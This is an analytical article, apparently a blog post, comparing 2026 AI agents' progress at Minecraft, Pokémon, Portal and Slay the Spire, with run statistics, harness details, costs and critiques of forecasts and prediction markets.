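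Malde also chose the seed and the route in advance, supplied known coordinates, and set the difficulty to Peaceful, which removes most hostile monsters. Blazes and Endermen don't appear on Peaceful, and ASCII.jp doesn't explain how the run opened the End portal without them. Like human speedrunners, the pair killed the dragon with beds, which explode when a player tries to sleep in the End.

Another experiment by Su and colleagues suggests that knowing the map helps a lot. They asked new agents to find iron, diamond or gold in a world that an earlier agent had explored. The new agents succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts when they had the earlier agent's full memory, compared with 1 of 12 when they had no memory of the world. Memory that stopped before the earlier agent found the ore didn't help.

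Malde's run shows that a planner and a fast decision model can follow a prepared route at close to speedrunning pace, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they could find that route or survive the monsters along it.

### Four agents, 27 hours and 605 deaths

Faldor and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave their system much less help. They put four agents running Gemini 4 Argon, each controlling one character, into a random world on Easy difficulty and told them to kill the dragon. The instructions contained no strategy and assigned no roles, and no human intervened during the run.

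Each agent wrote a short program, ran it, read the text it returned and then wrote another. The team ran 2,783 programs before it won, and the median program lasted 33.5 seconds. The game kept running between programs, so the run covered about 81 Minecraft days of 20 minutes each, which matches the 27 hours of real time. Each character had a program running only about 40% of the time.

| Point reached | Time from the first program |
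|---|---|
| Nether portal lit | 1 h 42 min |
| Blaze rods | 4 h 17 min |
| Eyes of Ender | 10 h 43 min |
| End portal lit | 13 h 17 min |
| Team enters the End | 13 h 33 min |
| Last crystal destroyed | 26 h 34 min |
| Dragon killed | 27 h 14 min |

Some of the play was very good. The agents hunted Endermen from shelters with ceilings two blocks high, because an Enderman is nearly three blocks tall and can't get in. To find the stronghold, one agent threw an Eye from each of two places and calculated where the two flight paths crossed. On the first path, the point at distance t was

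(x, z) = (17.5 + 0.3237t, −164.5 − 0.9461t)

The second path crossed it at t ≈ 1,280, which gives (432, −1376). The portal room was at (463, −1406), only 43 blocks away.

The fight with the dragon went much worse. The agents had been in the End for about seven and a half hours before one of them pointed out that the crystals were healing the dragon. Any guide to the fight explains this, and according to the paper, Gemini has extensive knowledge of Minecraft from its training. The agents apparently either didn't recall this fact or didn't act on it. They then spent another four hours and forty minutes climbing pillars of dirt to reach the crystals and punching them.

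The team died 605 times, or about once every 11 minutes per character. Infobae's *Gemini de Google logra terminar Minecraft después de 27 horas* (2026) attributes 351 deaths to common monsters, 69 to the dragon, 67 to drowning, 57 to falling into the void and 47 to lava. The total slightly exaggerates how badly the team played, because agents sometimes jumped into the void on purpose to get back to their beds. They won partly because dying set them back little and teammates could recover dropped items. When an agent drowned with all twelve Eyes, another collected them with two and a half minutes to spare.

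The paper compares the run with HowLongToBeat's median of 45 hours for people who finish Minecraft's main story. This comparison favors the team, because its four characters each played for about 27 hours, or about 109 hours in total. Many of the people were probably also building houses and exploring rather than heading straight for the dragon.

Model use up to the win cost about $520 at Gemini's introductory price, or $1,040 at its standard price. Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* gives higher figures, $810 and $1,620, because it covers the whole session, including a fifth agent that only observed and a day of activity after the dragon's death. 24tv.ua's *ШІ-агенти Google першими у світі отримали унікальне досягнення в Minecraft* divides the $1,620 by the 27 hours before the win and gets $60 an hour, but the correct rate for the players at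 the standard price is about $38 an hour.

Two weaknesses matter for forecasting. Faldor and colleagues describe only one run. They say it was the first they launched, so they didn't pick it from many failures, but a system that wins half the time would also win its first run half the time. The agents also had a web search tool. None of their game programs used the web, and the agents didn't mention it in their chat, but they could have searched outside the game.

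### Was it the first?

Faldor and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, their AI agents are the first to complete Minecraft autonomously using only the standard Mineflayer library, with no seed scouted in advance and no other game-specific tools written by people. The claim looks right with all of those conditions included. 24tv.ua's headline omits the conditions and calls the agents the first in the world, though the article itself quotes the conditions.

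The paper cites two earlier dragon kills, Malde's and one on 15 September 2026 by a single Claude Opus 5 agent. The Claude agent played on Normal difficulty, where monsters do more damage than on Easy. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* reports that the run took about three hours. The agent had 37 ready-made Minecraft tools, so people had already solved part of the problem for it.

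Given this earlier win, Vals AI's claim that Astra had gone further in Minecraft than any previous AI system can be true only of systems that play through the screen.

| | Vals AI | Malde | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra and Jev | Four Gemini 4 Argon agents |
| Interface | Screen and ordinary computer controls | Game data and commands through Mineflayer | Game data and self-written programs through Mineflayer |
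| Seed | Not reported | Chosen in advance | Random |
| Difficulty | Not reported | Peaceful | Easy |
| Human help | Not reported | Route and coordinates | None during the run |
| Result | Six blaze rods and three pearls, then lost its stores | Killed the dragon | Killed the dragon |
| Time | 141 hours | 8 min 43 s | 27 h 14 min (27.23 hours) |
| Model cost | Not reported | $0.97 | About $520, or $1,040 at the standard price |

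### The human record and the ten-minute markets

In the random seed glitchless (RSG) category, human speedrunners play in a new random world and can't use banned bugs. The record is 6 minutes 36 seconds, according to a 24tv.ua article based on IGN's coverage. That figure isn't from the official leaderboard, but it is consistent with the Google DeepMind paper, which gives the record as under seven minutes.

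The Gemini team took about 250 times as long as the record. Malde's run took about a third longer than the record, but it used a known seed, which removes the exploration that makes RSG difficult. Speedrunners also abandon worlds that start badly, so a record is the best of many attempts, while Faldor and colleagues made only one attempt and reported it.

Manifold, a forecasting site where people trade with play money, has markets on whether an AI will complete an RSG run in under ten minutes. *AI beats Minecraft (RSG) in under 10 minutes before 2027?* stood at 12% on 8 March 2026, and *AI beats Minecraft (RSG) in under 10 minutes before 2028?* stood at 44% a day later. These prices imply a 32% chance of a first success during 2027. If no AI succeeds in 2026, the implied chance for 2027 rises to 0.32 / 0.88, or about 36%. Both prices predate all three runs by six months, so they don't show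 how traders reacted to the runs.

The run must use the Java version of Minecraft and generally follow the RSG rules, except those that matter only because the player is human. The AI can use a scaffold, or harness, but it can't slow the game down, get human help, or work out the seed to learn where structures are before seeing them. In August 2025 the market's creator also allowed Ninjabrain, a tool that helps players locate the stronghold, and software that tells the AI about blocks and creatures in its current field of view. The AI still isn't allowed to see through walls.

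| Condition | Vals AI | Malde | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills the dragon | No | Yes | Yes |
| Takes under ten minutes | No | Yes | No |
| Random world | Not reported | No | Yes |
| Java version | Not reported | Yes | Yes |
| No knowledge of unseen places | Apparently yes | No | No |
| No human help | Not reported | No | Yes |
| Game not slowed down | Not reported | Apparently yes | Yes |

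None of the runs meets the market's conditions. Malde's is the one a careless referee is most likely to accept by mistake, because "AI beats Minecraft in under nine minutes" sounds like a clear success. News coverage in the weeks after the Gemini paper doesn't seem to mention another dragon kill, let alone one in under ten minutes.

The criteria don't specify what an AI may see or how it may control the game. One trader noted that the leaderboard rules would limit it to what a human sees on the screen and to keyboard and mouse control. The creator relaxed the limit on what the AI sees but didn't clearly say whether it must use a keyboard and mouse, so it's unclear whether Mineflayer's direct commands would count.

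The other dispute is about what "AI" means. In September 2025 the market's creator said that hand-coded programs could qualify, even without machine learning. Some traders objected because they had thought the question was about neural networks. One of them described a hand-coded bot that had already beaten the game in about three hours, after many attempts and with the ability to see hidden blocks. The creator replied that nobody could hand-code a ten-minute run in a lifetime, so the distinction would hardly matter in practice.

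That reply seems too confident. Another trader worried about a system that is 95% hand-written and uses a language model for a few decisions during play. Malde's harness is close to that description, and it has already finished in under ten minutes on a prepared route. A similar system that could handle random worlds would restart the argument, with a play-money payout at stake.

A third trader thought the result would depend on whether anyone tried, rather than on whether it was possible. If so, it could become feasible well before it happens, because a laboratory could spend a lot of money on a ten-minute run and gain little beyond publicity.

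A broader Manifold market, *When will an AI be able to speedrun a popular video game*, is about an AI beating the best human time in any game. The chosen category must have at least 30 speedrunners and a human record longer than three minutes. The AI must play in real time and can't use information unavailable to a human runner during a run. It can learn from online videos but not directly from people's recorded inputs, which would arguably exclude Video PreTraining because it used recorded keypresses.

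On 14 October 2025, traders gave a 15% chance that the first success would come in 2025, 20% for 2026, 17% for 2027 and 46% for 2028 or later. They still gave 1.1% to 2024, which had ended without a success. Only about ten people had traded, so these odds deserve little weight.

### Building, machines and self-chosen goals

Killing the dragon requires very little building, which is what many people play Minecraft for. Su and colleagues ran one small building test, in which an agent stood on a cleared platform with enough materials and had to build and light a Nether portal from written instructions, using a first-person view. The agent with their memory system finished within 6,000 steps, but agents with two rival systems failed. The Gemini team lit its portal in under two hours, including the time to gather materials, but its programs could place each block by coordinates. The comparison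 shows how much the interface matters, even for a simple frame. Neither result is evidence of whether an AI could design a building that people would admire.

Skill with redstone is easier to test. Redstone carries signals, and players use it to make automatic doors, sorting machines and working computers. A referee could ask for a machine that adds two four-bit numbers and check all 256 possible pairs of inputs. To measure expert level, the referee would also need to know how quickly practised players build such a machine and how small they can make it. None of the three dragon runs tested redstone skill, though Astra's blaze farm was a kind of machine.

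Larger open-ended goals are hard to score. In a test reported in late October 2026, Y Combinator Labs and the start-up Olam Labs told 50 agents running GPT-6.1 Sol to build a thriving civilization in three hours. According to the Tom's Hardware article *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’*, the agents abandoned many of their early projects after monsters attacked on the first night. Four of them later spent 11 minutes deciding who would use one piece of fertilizer on one wheat plant.

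Berliner Zeitung's *50 KIs sollten eine Zivilisation gründen* reports 22 deaths in the first 20 minutes and about 5,900 messages overall. Each agent sent roughly 39 messages per hour, compared with about two for the Gemini team. The Gemini agents had a definite target, the dragon, which may have helped them agree on what to do, but the two tests also used different models and team sizes. Berliner Zeitung notes that the civilization test was a single run with a single model.

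The researchers concluded that the colony never thrived, and it is hard to disagree. But they set no threshold for "thriving" and had no group of 50 people to compare the colony with. If the agents had built a few farms and a town hall, people could have argued over whether they had succeeded.

In all of these experiments, people also chose the AI's goal. Human players often choose their own goals, such as building a railway across the map or a copy of their street, and change them as they go. Astra's potato farming wasn't part of its assignment, but there is no reason to think Astra was pursuing a project rather than stuck. To test whether an AI can choose its own goals, researchers could put it in a world without instructions for a month, then ask experienced players to judge what it made alongside worlds made by people.

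## Pokémon and a forecast scored within the year

Pokémon gives players much more direction than Minecraft does. In *Pokémon Red* and its twin *Pokémon Blue*, which came out in Japan in 1996, the player walks through towns and caves, catches creatures and trains them to fight. Eight gym leaders each award a badge to players who beat them. The game ends when the player defeats four experts, called the Elite Four, and then the Champion. Many children have finished the game, but Claude was unable to finish it for more than a year.

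### Why a children's game was hard

Battles are turn-based, and very little happens on the map until the player moves, so a model can take as long as it likes over each button press. This removes the speed problem that general models have in real-time games, but many others remain. The game takes a person tens of hours, so the model has to keep good notes, as in Minecraft. It also has to find its way using small, pixelated pictures. Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at New York University, thinks the first challenge is interpreting these pictures, and asks "What do these pixels mean?" in NYU's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge*.

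The game also has many sub-goals that depend on each other. To get through the Silph Co. office tower, for example, the player must find a key card in an out-of-the-way room.

David Hershey of Anthropic, which develops Claude, built the livestream Claude Plays Pokémon. He told Engadget, in *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, that he wanted to see how Claude performs when it "needs to work over a very long period of time".

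### From the third gym to the credits

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the first player to attract attention, in early 2025. Its harness supplied text from the game's memory, a navigation tool, notes and a second copy of Claude that criticized those notes. Claude took about 35,000 actions to get near the third gym, and Tom's Guide's *Claude AI has been continously playing Pokémon Red for over a month* reported that it still hadn't finished the game.

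Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* in May 2025, after 406 hours. Julian Bradshaw and a friend (2026), in *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, attribute this to a stronger harness. The harness included a small map, data on which tiles Gemini could walk on, and separate agents for finding routes and solving boulder puzzles.

OpenAI's models came next. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* reports that GPT-5 finished the game in 6,470 steps, compared with 18,184 for o3, an earlier model. The record was only among AI models, and TweakTown's *ChatGPT-5 just beat Pokémon Red in record time for an AI* notes that the best humans are still much faster. According to *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow-up*, the harnesses for other companies' models gave significantly more help than Claude's did.

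Claude improved slowly. Opus 4.5 spent about 50,000 steps in Silph Co. because it had concluded that items on the ground were worthless and kept ignoring the key card. Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road, the last cave, in about 30,000 steps, then got stuck for months on puzzles in which the player pushes boulders onto floor switches. Bradshaw and his friend say it couldn't see the switches. Some viewers disagreed because they had watched Claude notice the odd-looking tile and dismiss it as decoration, though a child looking for somewhere to push a boulder would probably try that tile first.

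Opus 4.7 solved the boulder puzzles and finished *Pokémon Red* in May 2026. Its harness marked walkable tiles and had two new tools, for zooming in on the screen and saving screenshots. It could also press more buttons per step than earlier versions. By then Hershey had removed other aids, including the critic and some hints about the graphics.

The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, on her blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), says this run took about 112,000 steps over several months. She may have confused two runs, because Bradshaw and his friend give the same step count for the time Opus 4.5 spent in a single building, the Cinnabar Mansion. Opus 4.5 was also still playing in January, and Opus 4.6 was then stuck for months, so this run, which ended in May, is unlikely to have lasted several months.

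In June, Claude Fable 5 finished *FireRed*, the 2004 remake. It used "a minimal, vision-only harness", according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*. Cotra puts the run at about 50 hours of play. The table compares these runs with a human playthrough of about 25 hours, which is Hu's rough figure for *FireRed* in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*.

| Run | Main help from the harness | Result | Human comparison |
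|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, *Red*, 2025 | Game data, navigation tool, critic | Reached the area of the third gym | Over a month without finishing |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, *Blue*, May 2025 | Map, walkable tiles, route and puzzle agents | Finished in 406 hours | About 16 times as long |
| o3, *Red*, 2025 | More than Claude had | Finished in 18,184 steps | Steps don't convert to hours |
| GPT-5, *Red*, 2025 | More than Claude had | Finished in 6,470 steps | Steps don't convert to hours |
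| Claude Opus 4.7, *Red*, May 2026 | Walkable tiles, zoom, saved screenshots | Finished; 112,000 steps is doubtful | Nearly a day on one boulder puzzle |
| Claude Fable 5, *FireRed*, June 2026 | Screenshots only, according to Anthropic | Finished in about 50 hours | About twice as long |

The step counts can't be used to rank the models, because how much a model can do in one step depends on the harness. One viewer thought Opus 4.7 would look slower than Opus 4.6 if someone counted button presses instead.

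### One model with two harnesses

Jev, the fast decision model from the StarCraft and Minecraft experiments, shows how much a harness can matter. It can't read a screen, and when the developer Christian Mathiesen let it choose buttons directly, it "never left Pallet Town", where the game begins, according to Tom's Hardware's *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (2026).

Jev finished *Pokémon Red* in under a week, on 23 September 2026, using a harness built by another developer, Andrew Boyd. The harness gave Jev a list of options and relevant facts at each decision. Claude Opus 5 monitored the log and rewrote the options when Jev got stuck, and some changes came from viewers' tips. The harness's change log had 474 entries, most of them responses to failures such as walking into the same closed entrance 53 times.

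The two developers' harnesses probably differed in other ways, but the gap between the starting town and the end of the game is too large for small details to explain. Opus 5 and the developer had decided much of what was worth considering.

Stronger models need less of this help. By about March 2026 a Gemini model had finished *Pokémon Blue* without the map, the tile data or the prepared agents, though it could still write programs to find routes.

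### Playing a game the model has read about

Anthropic didn't publish Fable's harness, its number of attempts or its cost, so Hu built a harness that gave the model only a screenshot and its own notes. Fable 5 won the first badge in a Chinese translation of *FireRed* after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. Hu stopped the run at 2,000 turns, after 6 hours and 45 minutes. The result supports Anthropic's claim about the harness, but only for the first of eight badges.

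Fable also already knew the story. Its note that it would have to fetch "Oak's Parcel" appears in the logs 141 turns before the game mentioned this item, even though Hu had told it not to rely on its memory of Pokémon. In *Pokémon Crystal*, with the same harness, it failed to get past one early route in 763 turns and three starts. Hu thinks it did better in *FireRed* because it had memorized that game in more detail. One obstacle in one game is weak evidence for that, but a later run also fits this explanation. In Hu (2026), *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only*, the model also knew the game's story well, and it progressed faster than in *FireRed*.

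Earlier models relied on memory too. The first Gemini run got well past an early Claude because Gemini remembered that the way out of Cerulean City was behind a tree the player can cut down.

### Portal, in three dimensions

In September 2026, a general model, GPT-6 Astra, reached the credits of the 3D game *Portal* after 23 hours and 43 minutes. In the game, the player crosses a series of rooms by firing linked doorways onto walls, floors and ceilings. A developer known as CozyBlaze connected Astra to the game. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that the run took 3,336 tool calls.

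The harness sent Astra screenshots and the player's position and viewing direction, and it paused the game while the model worked out its next inputs. The game was paused for more than 90% of the run, and the footage lasts about two hours with the pauses removed. People usually finish *Portal* in a few hours, including the time they spend thinking.

Hardwareluxx's *Nach über 23 Stunden durchgespielt* adds that Astra had no web search and that the developer reported no manual intervention. But *Portal* dates from 2007 and has many published solutions, which Astra may have learned in training. The run is good evidence that a general model can navigate a 3D space and carry out a long series of puzzle solutions. Because of the pauses, it isn't evidence that Astra could make the game's timed jumps at normal speed. CozyBlaze says the run shouldn't be treated as a benchmark.

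### What Cotra predicted in January

In January 2026, on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra listed five tasks that she thought AI couldn't yet do. She gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do each one by 31 December. One was to play Pokémon, or another game about as hard, "at least as well as a typical ten year old". The AI had to do this without special fine-tuning and with no more help than the Claude Plays Pokémon harness gave.

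She listed another five tasks that AI probably still wouldn't be able to do, which implies about a 20% chance that it could do each one. One was to match a top player's win rate at *Slay the Spire 2*, a strategy card game, with a generic harness and no guides to the game in the AI's training data.

In August, Cotra wrote that the Pokémon item seemed to have "already been falsified". This sounds as if her 80% forecast had failed, but she meant the opposite. She was using "falsified" to mean that AI had done something it couldn't do in January. The difference matters for her score:

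- Pokémon, if AI has done it: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- Pokémon, if a reader takes "falsified" to mean that it hasn't: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

She judged the *Slay the Spire 2* task still unmet, and if that holds until the end of the year, her forecast for it will also score 0.04. But in August she restated the task as matching a top player "who's been playing for 50 hours". The score should be based on the January wording, which had no such limit and was harder to meet because top players may have practised for far longer.

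Cotra is probably right about the Pokémon verdict if finishing in twice the length of a normal playthrough is good enough. Opus 4.7 used the harness named in the forecast, but it played much more slowly than a child. The verdict therefore depends mainly on Fable, whose harness was thinner than the forecast required. Nobody has published data on how typical ten-year-olds do, and some surely never finish.

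Cotra treats the 50 hours as real time, but that needs checking. If the figure came from the in-game clock, the real time could be much longer, because in Hu's session that clock advanced only 19 minutes in nearly seven real hours.

Her footnote limits the AI's cost to roughly what someone would have to pay a human to do the same task, which is also hard to apply. If each badge cost as much as Hu's first, the whole game would cost about $520, or $21 for each hour of a 25-hour human playthrough. That seems to be within the limit, but later parts of the game are longer and harder, so they could cost more. The forecast would also exclude training on Pokémon, and Anthropic hasn't said whether it trained Fable on the game.

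Metaculus forecasters also did well on Pokémon in 2026, after being clearly too optimistic in 2025. According to a follower of the stream who commented on Bradshaw's post, the forecasters had expected since February that Claude would win in May or June.

### Hours or compute?

Cotra thinks that comparing hours undersells the model. She estimates that a child's brain does about 10^15 calculations per second, and that a frontier model needs perhaps 4 × 10^11 for each token, a word or piece of a word. One second of the child's thinking then equals

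10^15 / (4 × 10^11) = 2,500 tokens

and she concludes that Claude was significantly more efficient at learning the game.

She gives no token count for the run, but Hu's logs allow a rough test. At Hu's pace of about 296 turns per hour, 50 hours would be about 14,800 turns. In a typical turn, the model received 1,073 new tokens and reused stored results for 18,683 cached tokens. Hardwareluxx gives actual totals for the *Portal* run.

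| Run | New tokens | Equal to | All tokens, with cached ones | Equal to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, *FireRed* (estimate) | 16 million | 1.8 hours of a child's thinking | 292 million | 32 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, *Portal* | 8.4 million | 56 minutes | 435 million | 48 hours |

New tokens are the better measure of computation, because the model doesn't have to reprocess cached tokens from the start. The *FireRed* estimate leaves out the reasoning Fable wrote each turn, but another 1,000 tokens per turn would only raise it to about 3.4 hours. On Cotra's assumptions, both models used less computation than a person would.

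The weakest assumption is the brain estimate, since published values differ by several powers of ten. If the true value is 10^14, Fable's 1.8 to 3.4 hours become 18 to 34 hours, about the same as a human playthrough.

The ranking reverses if the human's cost is only the energy the brain uses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI on unfamiliar games, puts the electricity equivalent of a brain at about 0.6 cents per 90 minutes. At that rate, 25 hours of Pokémon costs about 10 cents, compared with $65.40 for Fable's first badge. This comparison is unfair to the model because its price also covers hardware and profit, while the brain's covers only power.

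Cotra prefers compute because she uses games to measure how well a model learns while playing. But her calculation leaves out the compute used in training, when Fable learned about Oak's Parcel. That knowledge reduces the thinking Fable needs during play, just as memorizing a walkthrough would for a child. Unlike her *Slay the Spire 2* forecast, her Pokémon forecast doesn't exclude models trained on guides to the game.

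## Slay the Spire: general models against trained specialists

*Slay the Spire* is a single-player card game in which the player climbs a tower full of monsters and usually dies before reaching the top. The goal is always to beat the final boss, so the game tests long-term planning but not the ability to choose goals. The sequel, *Slay the Spire 2*, entered early access in March 2026. By late November, a specialist agent had won about 80% of its games with one character at the sequel's highest standard difficulty, while the best reported win rate for a general model was 35%.

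### How a run works

The player starts each attempt, or run, with a small, weak deck of cards. In a fight, they draw a few cards each turn and spend a limited amount of energy to play them, mostly to attack or to block damage. Enemies show what they are about to do, so the player can plan for the coming turn. After most fights, the player can take one of several new cards, or none. Between fights, they choose a path through a branching map of shops, resting places and harder fights. A complete run has three acts and about 50 floors. *AlphaDefect* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) puts a complete run with one character, the Defect, at about 800 decisions, 85% of them in fights.

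Choosing cards is hard because a deck that gets the player through the early floors often can't beat the final bosses. Taking more cards helps in the short term, but those bosses have so much health that the deck needs damage that keeps growing during the fight. Junpei Komiyama, one of AlphaDefect's developers, said in AUTOMATON's *『Slay the Spire 2』のアセンション10に“80％勝てるAI”は「石の加湿器」が大好きで、絶対に捨てゲーしない鬼メンタル* that a card taken in the first act may win the boss fight in the third, but that taking it may also get the player killed in the first.

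Slay the Spire randomizes the map, the cards on offer and the order of the draw, so winning a run depends partly on luck. A single win is therefore weak evidence of skill, like a single diamond in Minecraft. A win rate over many new seeds is much stronger evidence, and researchers can measure it quickly because a run is short compared with a game of Minecraft or Pokémon.

A win rate should also be reported with its difficulty level. Difficulty levels in Slay the Spire are called Ascensions, and each one adds another handicap. They run from 0 to 20 in the original and from 0 to 10 in the sequel, where Ascension 10 ends with two consecutive boss fights. In *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts*, Chen and Xie (2026) trained agents that won about 80% of their runs at Ascension 0 of the sequel but only 8% at Ascension 10.

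Another condition to settle is whether to allow reloading. In the original game, a player who quits during a fight and continues later gets the same fight with the same draws, so they can learn what is coming and try again. A program that reads the run's seed can also look up what will happen later in the run. AlphaDefect's main results exclude both reloading and seed reading.

### How well people play

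According to *AgenticSTS* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the sequel's developer reports that players win 16% of runs at Ascension 0. At Ascension 10, people who upload their runs to the statistics site Spire Codex win 11% to 20%, depending on the character and the version of the game. The win rates are similar despite the higher difficulty, probably because people who play at Ascension 10 and upload their runs are much more practised than the average buyer.

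Top players reportedly win at least 80% of runs at the highest difficulty of either game, but such players are rare on Spire Codex. Chen and colleagues counted players who had uploaded at least 20 Ascension 10 runs with a given character. Their counts for five characters add up to 667 player-character records, and 19 of these (2.8%) have a win rate of 80% or more. Some of those 19 were probably due to luck, since a player whose true win rate is 70% has about a 24% chance of winning at least 16 of 20 runs.

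Reaching that level takes a lot of practice. GamesRadar+'s *Analyst proves "Slay the Spire 2 players are obsessed"* reports an estimate that the average player has spent nearly 84 hours on the sequel and that about 65,000 players have spent more than 500. The newsletter Bayjinger reports that the sequel's high achievers often mention having played the original for a thousand hours and think most of that experience carries over.

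### General models: from no wins to 35%

In 2025, one language-model agent played the original Slay the Spire using screen images and a mouse, and cleared 13 of the roughly 50 floors at Ascension 0. In early tests on the sequel, the AGI-Eval benchmark recorded no wins at Ascension 0 for any of five setups with leading models, though the number of attempts varied.

Cheng and colleagues built a harness called AgenticSTS to study what a model should remember during a run. Many harnesses add the full history of the run to each request, so the requests keep growing. AgenticSTS instead writes a fresh request for every decision, with five parts: fixed instructions, the current state and legal actions, relevant game rules, summaries of past runs, and a library of "skills". A skill is a short piece of strategic advice included only when it applies, such as when the model faces a boss or chooses a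 card.

The agent won 3 of 10 runs at Ascension 0 without the memory and skills, and 6 of 10 with the skill library. The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2* says that the library doubled the win rate, but Cheng and colleagues are more cautious about the result. If the library made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about 37% of the time. They also tested the skills combined with summaries of past runs, and a version of the skills generated from templates. Both setups won 6 of 10. If all three setups are pooled, the agent won 18 of 30 runs with skills, but a gap at least this large would still appear by chance about 15% of the time. To have a good chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%, they would have needed roughly 40 runs in each condition, which would take more than 100 hours at their median of 80 minutes per run.

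The Decoder also suggests that the models themselves were less of a problem than the information they carried forward from earlier moves. The results don't support this very well, because the agent won three times even without the memory or skills, while the AGI-Eval setups never won. That part of the improvement must have come from something else in the harness, a different model, or luck. AgenticSTS also uses ordinary software and a faster model tier for about 500 smaller decisions per run, leaving a median of 67 for the main model.

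In another test, AgenticSTS moved up a level after each win and tried again after each loss. It attempted levels 6 to 8 when it could update its memory between runs and levels 2 to 4 when it couldn't. Reaching level 7 this way requires only one win at each lower level, a much weaker achievement than winning reliably at any of them.

Three months later, the results were much better. Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Simon Chen published the first results of a benchmark called SpireClimb on 14 October 2026, in *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel*. They write that leading models could barely beat the game "months ago". SpireClimb uses a computer-use harness, a kind in which the model normally works from the screen with a mouse and keyboard. These are the best models' win rates, as Chen and colleagues report them:

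| Game and level | Best general model | Top human players |
|---|---|---|
| Original, Ascension 0 | 98% | Not given |
| Original, Ascension 20, including the hidden final boss | 20% | At least 80% |
| Sequel, Ascension 10 | 35% | At least 80% |

Epoch AI summarizes the results as "90%+ at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest". The 20% is for the original game, where the hardest test includes an extra boss called the Heart, so the summary could make models seem worse at the sequel than they are.

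The 35% is well above the win rates of people who upload their Ascension 10 runs, but less than half that of top players. It may slightly overstate the models' ability, because the highest score among several models tends to include some luck. But it may already be out of date, because OpenAI and Anthropic have since released GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which Zvi Mowshowitz compares in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

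SpireBench, a separate test of 20 language models on the original Slay the Spire at Ascension 20, led to a similar conclusion. The best models matched the average human player but were far behind experts.

### AlphaDefect: billions of practice decisions

AlphaDefect is a set of specialist agents for Slay the Spire 2, with one neural network for each of six characters. Its developers trained the networks by reinforcement learning on the game's own code, without the graphics. The networks learned by playing the game repeatedly, without learning from human games. They couldn't train against copies of themselves, as AlphaStar did, because the game has no opposing player.

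The developers added rewards for progress, as OpenAI did with OpenAI Five. A network usually received 0.02 points for each floor, 0.1 for beating the first act's boss, 0.5 for the second's, 1.5 for the first of the two final bosses and 4 for winning the run. A winning run therefore earned about 7 points in total. Usually, half of the game copies played full runs, while the others practised single fights or the final pair of bosses. These practice games mostly started from decks and health totals that the network had reached itself, with new random draws.

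The developers also changed how training credits choices made outside fights. Their method gives less weight to unexpected results that come later, multiplying by 0.95 for each step of delay. Suppose a player picks a card and then fights a battle of 40 decisions. If every decision were a step, an unexpected win at the end would get only 0.95^40, or about 13%, of its full weight in judging the card. AlphaDefect treats the whole battle as one step, so the win counts in full. This is a sensible answer to Komiyama's problem, but the developers never tested how much it contributed.

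AlphaDefect's performance depended heavily on the structured data it receives, which includes calculated results such as the damage each card would do and the health the player would lose by ending the turn. In one experiment, the developers hid the identities of cards, relics (items with lasting effects), enemies and other content from a partly trained network and kept training it. It won none of 1,000 test runs, compared with 57% for an unchanged copy. Hiding only the calculated results lowered the win rate by 8 percentage points.

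In boss fights, and in some other hard fights for three of the characters, AlphaDefect can also search. It makes simulated copies of the position, reshuffles whatever the player can't see, tries the leading options and estimates how each would turn out. These are its win rates at Ascension 10:

| Character | Without search | With search | Runs uploaded by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | 76.7% | 80.3% | 14.8% |
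| Regent | 74.1% | 77.2% | 17.1% |
| Silent | 71.3% | 74.0% | 19.9% |
| Ironclad | 67.9% | 73.1% | 10.9% |
| Fool | 62.2% | 68.0% | 13.4% |
| Necrobinder | 63.1% | 67.6% | 11.5% |

AlphaDefect wins 80% of the time with the Defect and averages 73% across all six characters, so the 80% that AUTOMATON put in its headline applies only to the Defect. The average is expert level if that means winning far more often than regular players at the top difficulty. If it means matching the 80% that top players reach, only the Defect qualifies, and barely, since the margin of error runs from 78% to 82%.

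The developers measured these rates themselves, but they also showed five of the networks playing the released game on a public livestream. The networks won 645 of 866 runs, close to the 642.5 expected from the earlier tests. This is good evidence that the results don't depend on a quirk of the test software. Such a quirk may have inflated the results for Spire Mentor, an earlier specialist. Its developer reported an average win rate of 14% at Ascension 10, but Chen and Xie got 8.8% on their own setup. They say the original tests used a version of the game software that still gave out rewards between the two final bosses.

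AlphaDefect's losses also show how much luck remains in the game. The developers took 241 positions from lost runs, just before the final bosses, and replayed them with new draws. The same network won both fights 41% of the time. A solver that could see the draws in advance won both from 79% of the positions. No fair player could match that, so nobody knows how far above an 80% win rate a perfect player would get.

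### Narrow skill and cheap computers

The six networks together made 14.2 billion decisions in training, equivalent to nearly 18 million complete runs at 800 decisions per run. A person who has played for 500 hours, at an hour per run, has made about 400,000 decisions. The least-trained AlphaDefect network made 1.3 billion, over 3,000 times as many.

This practice produced a very narrow skill. When the developers had the Fool's network play as the Necrobinder, it won none of 192 runs. A human expert would have to learn the new cards but would still know how to block an attack. The Defect's network kept its win rate after an update to the game, once the developers added the new content to its data. But the update also introduced a harder mode called Dread, and the better of two networks trained for it won only 16.8% of its runs.

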